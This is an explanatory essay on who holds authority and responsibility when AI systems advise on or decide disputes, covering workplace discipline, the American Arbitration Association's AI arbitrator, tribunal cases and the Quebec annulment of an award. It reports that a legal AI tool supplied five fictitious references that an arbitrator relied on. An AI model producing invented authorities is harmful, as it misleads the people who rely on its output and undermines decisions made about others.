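# Decision authority and responsibility when AI systems advise on or decide disputes between people

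## What does it mean to decide a dispute, and to be responsible for the decision?

AI systems now take part in settling disputes between people. An employer may use one to summarise a complaint, suggest an outcome or draft the letter that closes the case, and arbitrators and online platforms use them in similar ways. Some systems issue the decision themselves. All these uses raise the questions of who has the authority to settle the dispute and who is responsible for the result, in the sense of having to answer for it. When a manager handles a case alone, she does both, because she weighs the evidence, signs the letter and explains it to the recipient. If she uses an AI system, it may do most of the weighing while she still signs and explains. Human advisers can produce the same split, since personnel departments often draft letters for managers to sign, but an AI system makes it much cheaper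 to arrange.

In an example dispute, two engineers, Ana and Ben, blame each other for a failed software release. Ana says that Ben changed the code late and told nobody. Ben says that Ana approved the release without running the tests. Their manager, Carla, must decide whether to issue a written warning, and to whom. An adviser in the personnel department and an AI tool each give her a view. The tool runs on a model made by one company, the developer. A second company, the vendor, sold the tool to Carla's company, which is the deployer because it puts the tool to use.

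### Authority, influence and expertise

Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a matter so that the result binds others. Whoever holds it in a dispute is the decider. Carla is the decider because her company's disciplinary procedure gives line managers the power to issue warnings. If she issues one to Ben, it goes on his file even if he disagrees or she is wrong. A mistaken warning stands until someone with the power to overturn it does so.

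Influence is the ability to change what a decider does. If Carla has followed the personnel adviser in every case for ten years, the adviser has enormous influence but still no authority. An email from the adviser announcing a warning for Ben would put nothing on Ben's file. Expertise differs from both influence and authority. A senior engineer who can tell from the logs which change broke the release knows more than Carla about the key fact in the case. That gives Carla a good reason to listen, but it doesn't give the engineer the power to issue a warning. Likewise, even if the AI tool were right more often than Carla, the authority to decide would stay with her until the company moved it.

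Influence can still become strong enough to make formal authority seem unimportant. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they dealt with at work. A recruiting director told them that the AI recommendation had become his team's starting point, and that anyone who disagreed with it had to explain why to the team. A recommendation proposes an outcome and binds nobody until a decider adopts it, so by that definition the director's team still held the authority. But having to justify disagreement made it easier to follow the system than to depart from it.

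### Mediation, advice and adjudication

Carla could mediate the quarrel, give advice or adjudicate. If she mediates, she helps Ana and Ben reach their own agreement, such as having a second person check every release from now on. A mediator can't impose an outcome, so if Ben walks out, the quarrel stays unsettled. She could instead privately advise Ben to admit the late change, but he could ignore her. If she adjudicates, she settles the dispute with a binding decision on what each of them claims. Courts adjudicate, and so do arbitrators, who are private deciders whose rulings the parties have agreed to accept. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator.

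An AI system's mistakes can do more damage in adjudication than in mediation. If the tool proposes a silly compromise in a mediation, Ana and Ben can refuse it, which is a fairly good safeguard. In adjudication they can't refuse the decision, so Ben's protection depends on how well somebody judged the case and on whether he can appeal.

In workplaces, the manager who mediates a dispute may also have to decide it days later, an overlap that courts mostly avoid. If the same AI tool takes notes during the mediation and then summarises the evidence for the decision, something Ben conceded for the sake of peace could become a finding against him.

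### Five senses of "responsible"

People use the word "responsible" for several relations between a person and an outcome. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished some of them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with the story of a sea captain who was responsible for his ship's safety in one sense and for its loss in another.

In the most minimal sense, being responsible for an outcome means causing it. If Ben's late change broke the release, he was responsible for the failure in the same way a power cut could have been. That alone doesn't mean he was at fault. An AI tool can be responsible in this sense as easily as a person can. For example, a summary that left out Ana's test records might cause Carla to warn the wrong engineer.

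Hart's role responsibility comes from holding a position. Carla is responsible for discipline in her team because that is part of her job, and she was responsible for it before anything went wrong. The review article *Responsibility Gaps* describes a related idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that of the person at whose desk the buck stops. Pettit distinguishes being that person from being a proper target of blame. Carla may have to put matters right after a bad decision even if she made no error in it.

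Answerability is the duty to give the people affected reasons for a decision. Ben asks why he received a warning and Ana did not, and Carla owes him an answer. If she replies that the tool recommended it, she has told him how the decision came about but given him no reason to think he was at fault.

A person is blameworthy if they are an appropriate target of moral criticism. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, the usual conditions are control over the outcome, relevant knowledge and the opportunity to act otherwise. Carla meets them if she had the logs on her desk and signed the warning without opening them. If she checked everything carefully but somebody had tampered with the logs, she still owes Ben an explanation, and presumably an apology, but it would be harsh to blame her. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to call for someone to be morally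 responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

The separation of answerability from blameworthiness follows the philosopher David Shoemaker, who calls blameworthiness "accountability". Shoemaker adds a third category, attributability, which concerns what an act reveals about a person. A needlessly curt warning letter may show that Carla is impatient, and people may think less of her for it even if she owes nobody an explanation of her tone. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, however, Smith argued in 2012 that all of Shoemaker's categories fit within answerability. This disagreement matters for a theory of responsibility, but much less for an employer. Either way, the person who must explain the warning to Ben may not be the person who deserves criticism for it, and the company needs to know who has each role.

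Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. Suppose the warning later counts towards Ben's dismissal, and a tribunal finds the dismissal unfair. The company may have to pay him even if every manager involved acted in good faith.

AI systems are already separating some of these senses of responsibility from authority. In the finance cases that Lee and colleagues studied, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans and bank staff passed the result on to customers. One banker explained that customers who were turned down asked her for the reason. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could offer the other little more than an apology. Two branch managers had seen customers refused because of a bankruptcy that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster,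 and the system gave the managers few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". By accountability they mean having to justify a decision, explain it or bear its consequences, which is broader than Shoemaker's use and includes most of what he calls answerability. Their sixteen interviews show that an organisation can leave a person answerable for a decision without giving them the power to change it or the reasons behind it. The interviews cannot show how common this arrangement is, and a loan application differs from a dispute between colleagues.

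### Who judges and who signs

Judging a case means working out what happened and what should follow, while signing means issuing the result with the authority to make it binding. The table shows five ways to use an AI system in Carla's case.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | Who judges | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice to one party | Helps Ana to write her account of the release | Carla | Carla |
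| Summary for the decider | Turns messages and logs into a timeline | Carla, on material that the tool selected | Carla |
| Recommendation | Proposes a written warning for Ben | The tool first, then Carla, so far as she weighs the evidence herself | Carla |
| Draft decision for sign-off | Writes the warning letter, with findings and reasons | The tool, unless Carla works through the case again | Carla |
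| Automatic decision open to appeal | Issues the warning under a company rule | The tool; a person judges only if Ben appeals | Nobody; the letter goes out in the company's name |

Carla signs in four of the five rows, so Ben can learn almost nothing from her signature about who judged his case. Delegation means passing on decision authority or the substance of the judgment. With the draft letter, Carla can pass on nearly all of the substance while keeping all of the authority. She acts as a reviewer when she checks a recommendation or a draft before it takes effect and can override it. Owning a decision requires more than reviewing, because she must have made the judgment herself and be ready to defend it.

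Even a harmless-looking summary, such as a timeline that omits one message, can settle the case before Carla starts to think about it. SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative*, from the US association of personnel professionals, calls for every timeline, summary or draft finding from an investigation tool to link to a specific place in the evidence, such as a page number or time stamp, so that the investigator can verify it. These links help the investigator catch false statements but are less help with omissions, because nothing in the summary links to a missing message.

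### How often people use AI in disputes

The best figures on employers come from HR Acuity, which sells software for managing employee complaints and investigations. Between January and March 2026, it surveyed 274 US organisations with at least 1,000 employees about their practice in 2025. In *Workplace Risk is Rising Faster Than Companies Can Respond* (2026), it reports that 70% of employee relations teams, the staff who handle these complaints and investigations, had experimented with AI or deployed it. About 46% used it to draft investigation reports, with human review required, and 45% used it to summarise interviews.

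The headline figure slightly overstates how widely AI is used. HR Acuity's *A Complete Guide to AI in HR and Employee Relations* also reports that only 11% of organisations had integrated AI widely into this work, and that 22% used it to spot gaps in an investigation or suggest follow-up questions. The study has so far found no measurable link between adopting AI and closing cases faster. Because HR Acuity sells software, its decision to publish this unfavourable result makes the other findings more credible.

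A broader survey by SHRM found lower adoption. It asked 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 39% said that their HR function had adopted AI. Labour and employee relations was among the areas where they used it least. The two surveys probably do not conflict, because HR Acuity asked large employers and counted experiments, while SHRM included small firms. In SHRM's sample, 60% of the largest organisations had adopted AI in HR, against 33% of small ones. On both sets of figures, AI in workplace disputes is used mainly by big companies, for summaries and drafts.

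Managers acting on their own may go further. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, commissioned in July 2026 by ResumeTemplates.com, a seller of CV templates. It found that 58% used AI to help decide whom to fire, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Every respondent already used AI for decisions about their staff, so these figures don't represent all managers, and layoffs are not disputes. While 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, they can do so only if they review it first.

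Employees use AI too, chiefly to write complaints. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and personnel leaders across Europe in August and September 2026, and 74% of them saw employees making more use of AI to prepare complaints, grievances or legal claims (LawFuel, *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses*, 2026). In Britain, the insurance and consulting firm Gallagher surveyed 501 employers. Of those that had seen a rise in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a contributing factor (Scottish Legal News, *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, 3 December 2026). WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances* gives a higher figure, 70%, but it comes from 921 people who attended an online seminar in July 2026,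 and people with a grievance problem are the most likely to attend.

All of these figures record what employers noticed or suspected. None of the surveys asked employees what they had done, and a long complaint full of statute references may come from a union representative or a relative with legal training. The firms that published the figures also sell help with disputes. Their accounts do agree on what the complaints look like. HR Acuity's *Tenth Annual Employee Relations Benchmark Study* describes detailed, legally framed documents with large bundles of evidence, which take investigators longer to work through. WorkNest warns that the complaints sometimes cite outdated law or another country's rules, and that using AI does not make a grievance more valid. If Ana's complaint runs to twelve pages and cites three statutes, Carla can infer much less from that than she could have a few years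 ago about how serious the complaint is or how much help Ana had.

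## Can the power to decide be handed to an AI system?

Whether a decider may hand her power to an AI system depends first on who gave it to her and on what terms. Carla's power comes from her company's disciplinary procedure, an arbitrator's from the parties' agreement, and a judge's or immigration officer's from statute. These sources usually give the power to a particular person or kind of person. For example, two companies that agreed to be bound by one arbitrator's decision have not agreed to be bound by the decision of someone he picks to replace him.

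### The rule against delegation

By default, someone who holds a delegated power can't delegate it further, a principle expressed in the legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*. In *Therrien* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a body with a statutory power must exercise it itself unless the statute expressly or implicitly allows otherwise.

In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to an arbitrator who had used AI, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). He explained that the rule covers arbitrators because parties choose an arbitrator for their expertise and experience, and so can expect that person to decide. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, which helps ensure that the award reflects only their own opinion. Citing the Quebec Court of Appeal, Sheehan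 added that deciders often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. A decider who has somebody else write the reasons loses that chance to catch the mistake.

But decision-makers have always had help, and long before AI, courts had to work out how much help was too much. Judges use law clerks, often recent graduates, to research and draft. Sheehan accepted clerks, research assistants, translators and conversations with colleagues, provided that the decision-maker remained responsible for the drafting.

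Arbitrators have a similar helper, the tribunal secretary, and courts have been fairly relaxed about secretaries. In the English case *P v Q* (2017), a tribunal's chairman meant to email his secretary asking for a reaction to a letter, but sent the email to one side's law firm by mistake. The judge refused to remove the arbitrators. He thought it better practice not to ask a secretary for views on the merits, but accepted that an arbitrator who received such a view could still decide independently. When Russia challenged awards of about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, it hired a linguist who attributed much of the awards' text to the tribunal's assistant. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected that complaint in 2020 because, even if the assistant had drafted large parts, the arbitrators had adopted the text as their own.

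The US Supreme Court was stricter about evidence in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum rates that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on conversations with his staff. The Court held that, if this was true, they had not received the full hearing that the statute required, because "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take, sift and analyse testimony, but the person deciding had to consider the evidence that justified the decision.

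The same litigation also made the rule hard to enforce. By the time the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the agents had questioned the Secretary at length about how he reached his decision. The Court disapproved, saying that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. The decider must actually consider the case, but the losing party has few ways to find out whether she did.

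In Carla's case, an AI tool that turns messages into a timeline does roughly what *Morgan* allowed subordinates to do. But if she signs the tool's letter without looking at the logs, she does what the livestock agents complained about.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, deals with the problem by asking for the parties' consent in advance. On 3 November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone.

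Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), an AI makes "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. Both sides consent to this when they accept the process. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the respondent has ten business days to accept. If the respondent refuses but the contract already provides for arbitration by the association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If both sides accept, the claimant has ten business days to submit evidence and arguments, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has another ten to reply. The AI tool summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can comment on the summaries.

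The tool also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the tool selects another. The two companies agreed to this process, but it is very different from choosing someone whose judgment they trust.

After that, according to the American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator*, the tool summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, analyses them, takes feedback from the arbitrator and drafts an award. The parties can't see any of these steps, including the analyses and the draft. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. Under the rules, the award is due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback stage.

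The American Arbitration Association insists in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that no case is decided by AI alone, that the human must catch the tool's errors, and that every award is the human's. This is correct about authority, but "preliminary decision" is probably a more candid description of the substance of the judgment. Like Carla with the draft letter she receives for sign-off, the arbitrator can change anything in the text, but how much judging the arbitrator does depends on how they spend those few days. The losing party would struggle to find out, because both sides agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any later lawsuit.

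The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). All the performance figures are the association's own. It projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75, while its website advertises resolution 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%. The projected times would be a cut of 40–50%, which doesn't fit well with the advertised gain in speed. The early figures also didn't come from completed cases. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel (2026), reported that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A respondent who expects to lose may well prefer the slower process.

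The association planned to extend the AI Arbitrator to other industries and larger claims during 2026, but in June it was still offering the tool only for construction cases. It expects to move into employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In March the association announced a related product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision. It presented the simulator as a way to see how an arbitrator might resolve a dispute (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The law firm Dechert expected the simulator to cover commercial as well as construction disputes from June.

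### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

In the Quebec case, nobody had asked the parties about AI. Centre de Santé Osman, which runs residential care for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for places that were available but unpaid from August 2019 to July 2022. Their agreement required Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, to give written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The health authority sent its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ gave notice in August 2024.

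The parties had chosen Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names. The health authority asked him to dismiss the claim because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ replied that Quebec's civil code forbids changing limitation periods by contract, and that the legal period was three years. Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day on 7 July 2025. On 8 August he upheld the 90-day deadline and dismissed the claim.

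Jeanniot's award cited a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award, and all five references were false. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, whereas Jeanniot had cited his source for a limit set by contract. His own reasoning relied on these five references, and the award's other citations appeared only where he summarised the parties' arguments.

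Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Sheehan did so on 22 April 2026. The health authority had argued that he needed expert evidence to find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, under which a fact needs only to be more likely than not. Since every legal source behind the award's reasoning was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

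The award may well have been right about the deadline. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that it violated public policy, and pointed to a genuine Court of Appeal decision that upheld a contractual duty to give notice of a claim within 120 days. The judgment also records an argument that an earlier arbitration on the same issue had ended differently, so the point was open to dispute. But a Quebec court can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Jeanniot's award was defensible, yet it was more vulnerable in court than a bad decision of his own would have been, because he apparently had not made it himself. The new arbitrator could dismiss Osman's claim for the same reason Jeanniot did, and that award would probably stand.

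Sheehan wrote that an award could stand despite false references or the use of AI as a drafting tool, for example if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, how far it damaged the integrity of the proceedings and what effect it had on the award. Jeanniot's false references failed that test because they were central to his reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that a proper look at the case law would have made him reconsider.

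### Did the arbitrator delegate his judgment?

The judgment contains no explanation from Jeanniot, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* quotes one he later gave to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. He said he had drafted the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning." He said he did not check them, because he trusted the service.

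If this is true, Jeanniot had already reached his result when he delegated some research to the tool, which the rule allows and judges routinely do with clerks. His fault would then be failing to read what came back. An arbitrator with a careless human assistant could have made the same mistake, and most people would call it negligence.

That defence is weaker than it looks, because the dispute was largely about a question of law. He had to decide whether the civil code allowed the 90-day clause, and his account mentions the facts and the contract but no legal sources. If he answered the question first and then requested authorities that agreed with him, he never tested his answer against a case that might have refuted it. The false references were also part of the award's reasoning. The award attributes to the Court of Appeal the view that such clauses are valid when they are clear and reasonable,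 and the argument relies on that view, so if the tool supplied it, the tool supplied some of the judgment.

Even by his own account, Jeanniot delegated more than checking. He chose the outcome himself but handed over part of the legal justification and the job of making sure it was sound. This is still much less than letting a machine decide the case, but the court's finding that his "authority was delegated" doesn't distinguish between the two.

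The evidence before the court could hardly have distinguished an arbitrator who let the tool decide everything from one who asked it only for footnotes, since both could have produced the same five references. If the tool had cited real cases, neither would have left any trace. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anybody could detect excessive reliance on AI without invented citations, and the Quebec judgment does not answer that question. As legal tools get better at citing real cases, courts will catch fewer arbitrators through invented citations, including those who delegate the most.

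*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how thin the evidence of AI use can be when an award contains no invented case law. LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, and asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, reports that the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and about wanting to finish before a trip.

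The law blog post The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the main arguments. According to LaPaglia, the award included facts that nobody had put in evidence, such as a claim that the children's game platform Roblox had done well with horror elements. A clerk working for his lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a machine wrote the paragraph containing that claim, and the output suggested that one had. Valve called this LaPaglia's only evidence of AI use. It added that his lawyer in the arbitration had recently been penalised for submitting citations invented by AI.

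On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case because the sum at stake did not exceed the $75,000 needed for federal jurisdiction, and she did not rule on the use of AI. ChatGPT's opinion about authorship was very weak evidence. The unsupported facts were the strongest part of LaPaglia's case, because an arbitrator who relies on material from outside the record denies the parties a chance to answer it, whether or not AI wrote the passage.

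Even with jurisdiction, an American court might not have reached the same decision as the Quebec court. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts cancel awards on narrow grounds such as bias, misconduct or excess of power, and the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough. The Quebec judgment may have more influence in other countries. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec provision closely resembles the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, and the United Nations model law on arbitration.

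### Could the parties agree to a fully automatic award?

Osman and the health authority had agreed to Jeanniot, not to an AI tool. Two companies might instead knowingly agree to let an AI system decide their dispute without human review. The case for upholding such an award is that an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so if they can appoint almost anyone, it is hard to see why they can't appoint a machine. The law professor Amy Schmitz made a similar argument to Bloomberg Government, saying that the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. But she also thought enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

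An arbitration award is more than an agreement between two parties, because the winner can ask a court to enforce it, and the court will do so without re-examining the merits. A state whose courts enforce awards can decide what qualifies as one, and the parties can't change that definition by agreement.

Under article 1450 of the French code of civil procedure, only a natural person may act as an arbitrator. The article is one of the rules on domestic arbitration, so its effect on international cases is less certain. Mayer Brown suggests, however, that a French court could also annul an award for breach of the tribunal's mandate if an arbitrator merely signed what an AI system had decided.

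In other countries the question is open. The New York Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators", and Akin Gump warns that a losing party could use those words to challenge an award from the American Arbitration Association's AI tool, even though a human signs the award. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thought a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

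Parties who want a machine to settle their dispute could try an ordinary contract in which each promises to pay whatever the system determines. If the loser refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and answer the usual defences, so the contract gives a weaker right than an arbitral award. Under present law, it may still be the safer way to get a fully automatic result. Consent can justify giving an AI system a large part in an arbitration, but it probably can't turn the system's output into an enforceable award everywhere, and it clearly can't do so in French domestic arbitration.

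Consent helps even less in court, where the parties don't choose the judge. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of September 2024, which Sheehan quotes, forbid judges to delegate their decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". In England and Wales, official guidance lets judges use AI for some tasks but holds them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. A working group of France's Cour de cassation, its highest civil court, concluded in April 2025 that human oversight and control of decisions were indispensable. The American Arbitration Association's guidance similarly requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, verify what a tool produces and disclose its use to the parties.

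Some of the reasons for these rules are better than others. Sheehan wrote that computer programs can't exercise discretion because they follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result. That describes older software, but it poorly describes language models, which respond to context and can give different answers to the same question. His argument that parties were promised a particular person's judgment will last longer because it doesn't depend on what the technology can do.

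### What carries over to an employer

Ana and Ben's company chose Carla without their input, and it could give her power to another manager or a panel by changing the procedure. The argument from the parties' choice therefore has little force in most workplaces. The rule against delegation does not itself stop a company from adopting a procedure in which an AI system issues warnings, although data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions.

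Carla has much less freedom to delegate the decision than the company does. The procedure names line managers, so if she privately lets the tool decide, she hands over a power without authorisation. The company may have bought the drafting tool and encouraged her to use it, but that does not clearly authorise her to sign whatever it drafts. *Therrien* allows authorisation to be implied as well as express, so if the company says nothing, its managers can't be sure whether they may let the tool decide.

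Some employers have also promised their staff a particular decision-maker. If a collective agreement sends grievances to an arbitrator whom the union and the employer choose together, the reasoning in the Quebec case applies almost unchanged. Schmitz expects particularly strong resistance to AI in labour arbitration because people's livelihoods are at stake. An individual contract can have the same effect as a collective agreement, for example by giving Ben a right of appeal to a named director.

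If the company promises a hearing, the maxim from *Morgan* is useful too, even where it isn't binding law. Suppose Ben tells Carla at the meeting that he phoned Ana about the late change, and Carla then signs a letter that the tool drafted the day before. Nothing Ben said at the meeting could affect the result. Many American employers can dismiss staff without a hearing, so their duty to hold one may come only from their own policy.

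The Court of Appeal's remark about writing reasons applies to managers as much as to judges. If Carla tries to explain in her own words why Ben deserves a warning and Ana doesn't, she may find that she can't. If the tool wrote a fluent draft for her, she would not discover this.

An employer's mistake may have different consequences from an arbitrator's. Sheehan left open whether a decision could stand despite a breach like Jeanniot's if the reviewing court asks whether the result was reasonable. Reviews of employers' decisions often apply that test, so a sound warning that Carla never thought about might stand. British tribunals are stricter about dismissals for misconduct. They ask whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct after a reasonable investigation, and a manager who didn't open the logs will find it hard to show that she held such a belief.

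That makes evidence of the manager's own thinking valuable. The health authority in the Quebec case relied on Federal Court rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. The court had rejected applicants' complaints that the software made the decisions, because the evidence showed that the officers had made them. Carla could produce similar evidence by writing down her view of the logs before she opens the tool's draft.

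## When does an AI recommendation count as the decision?

British employment tribunals have had to work out how far a personnel department may influence a manager's decision. In one case, the manager's drafts survived and provide an unusually good record of that influence.

### The manager who changed his mind

Robin Ramphal inspected aviation security for Britain's Department for Transport. He drove long distances in hire cars and paid his expenses with an official credit card. After an audit, the department appointed David Goodchild, who had never handled a disciplinary case, both to investigate Ramphal and to decide what should happen to him. Ramphal said he had used the wrong card by mistake for a £13.45 meal and £23.58 of petrol, and he repaid both. The larger worry was that he seemed to buy more petrol than his work required.

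The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr I R Ramphal v Department for Transport* (2015) describes how Goodchild's report changed. His first draft, in September 2012, found that the misuse was not deliberate, called Ramphal's explanations for the petrol plausible and proposed a final written warning. He sent it to the personnel department. Its staff, with a lawyer present, asked him whether he had considered that Ramphal's own credit card was a different colour from the official one. The head of the department then wrote that three mistakes seemed "at best careless" and that Ramphal's ignorance of the hire-car rules raised a question about his integrity. In October, Goodchild's second draft found that Ramphal had knowingly misused the card and recommended dismissal. In December he went back to a final warning. He met personnel staff again in January 2013, returned to dismissal, and dismissed Ramphal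 in March.

Nobody doubted that Goodchild had the authority to decide. The personnel department had promised managers, "We won't make decisions for you, that's your job". Goodchild insisted that the decision had been his, and the first tribunal believed him. On appeal, Judge Serota thought this left the main question unanswered. No new evidence seemed to explain why Goodchild had become so much harsher, so the drafts suggested improper influence. The first tribunal should have given clear reasons for rejecting that inference.

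Serota relied on *Chhabra*, a Supreme Court case about a psychiatrist whose employer had proposed extensive changes to an investigator's report. The investigator accepted some of the changes, which strengthened the criticism of the psychiatrist. The Supreme Court held that the report had to be the investigator's own product. Serota thought this applied more strongly to Goodchild, who was both investigator and decider. Advisers could explain the law and the procedure, check that the report was clear and complete, and point out how the employer had punished similar conduct, but they had to leave Ramphal's credibility and guilt to Goodchild. Ramphal was entitled to hear about any representations to Goodchild that went further.

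Serota sent the case back to the original judge to decide whether the influence had been improper and whether it had changed the result. Ramphal's barrister asked him to rule on the point himself, but he refused, and he did not find the dismissal unfair.

His line between procedure and guilt is hard to apply. The question about the colour of the credit cards concerned Ramphal's credibility, but a careful decider would have wanted somebody to ask it. Some of the advice also helped Ramphal. The first tribunal found that Goodchild's employers had alerted him to weaknesses in the line manager's petrol calculations, and that his closer examination cut the amount of petrol that appeared unauthorised by more than three-quarters. A strict ban on factual advice would have made that investigation worse. The requirement that deciders reach their own decisions is the more defensible part of *Ramphal*.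 Goodchild could listen to a point about the evidence, but he had to weigh it himself and be able to explain why it changed his mind.

In a later case, personnel staff at the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, wrote a script for a manager to use at a disciplinary hearing over an anonymous email. The script called it "one of the most unpleasant emails I've read", according to the law firm BDBF's *Pre-prepared disciplinary scripts and evidential disputes*. The employee, J. Alom, argued that this showed the manager had made up his mind in advance. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected the argument in *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), because the first tribunal had heard the manager give evidence and was entitled to accept that the decision was his alone and that he had considered what Alom told him. Henderson, in *EAT ruling highlights the risks in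 using a prepared script*, warns that a script that goes beyond law and procedure can still make an independent decision harder to prove.

In Alom, somebody else had written the words the manager used. The evidence of influence was much stronger in Ramphal, where drafts showed the manager's view moving towards his advisers' view after he spoke to them. If Carla signs a letter that an AI tool wrote, she is roughly in the position of the manager in Alom. If she thinks Ben made an honest mistake, consults the tool and then accuses him of deceit, she is closer to Goodchild, the manager in Ramphal.

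### When the adviser is a chatbot

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that managers already paste investigation notes and draft outcomes into AI tools. Suppose Carla pastes in Ana's and Ben's accounts and asks which of them is telling the truth. A personnel adviser who answered that question would cross Serota's line, and there seems to be little reason to treat a chatbot's answer more leniently.

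But this is an argument by analogy. Howard Kennedy's *AI in employment procedures* discusses managers who use AI to resolve disputed facts, and the law firm knew of no employment tribunal that had formally considered this use. It expects such decisions to be hard to defend, because the manager must have "owned" the decision and the employee had no say in the prompt. A differently worded prompt might have produced a different answer. If Carla asks the AI whether Ben hid the late change, she has already framed the case in Ana's terms.

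Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, compare the use of a chatbot to improper influence by personnel staff. They start from the tribunals' test, which requires a genuine belief in the misconduct, held on reasonable grounds. They argue that generative AI can't do this part of the manager's job because it predicts likely words and can't form a belief. This does little to support their comparison, because personnel officers can form beliefs, and the objection in *Ramphal* was that their beliefs might have replaced Goodchild's. The tribunal will want to know what Carla believed and why, whether or not a chatbot can believe anything.

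Their point about reasonable grounds is better. If a summary leaves out context or misstates the evidence, Carla may sincerely believe that Ben is guilty and still lack good grounds for it. They advise managers to use AI only after deciding which allegations to uphold and why, and then only to help write the letter. This is the safest course, but *Ramphal* and *Chhabra* don't require it. Both allow an investigator some help making a report clear and complete, which seems to include help with an accurate timeline.

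I doubt it would help an employer much to argue that Serota objected to people "lobbying" Goodchild, whereas a chatbot has no stake in the result and responds only because Carla asked. Ramphal was entitled to a decision by the appropriate officer, whatever the motives of the people who influenced that officer.

In *Alom*, the employer had withheld interview transcripts from the employee. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found no unfairness, partly because the deciding manager hadn't seen the transcripts either. If Carla reads a chatbot's assessment of Ben's honesty and Ben never sees it, her company can't make that argument.

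### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union addresses the same problem in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Because the restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could seemingly avoid it just by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

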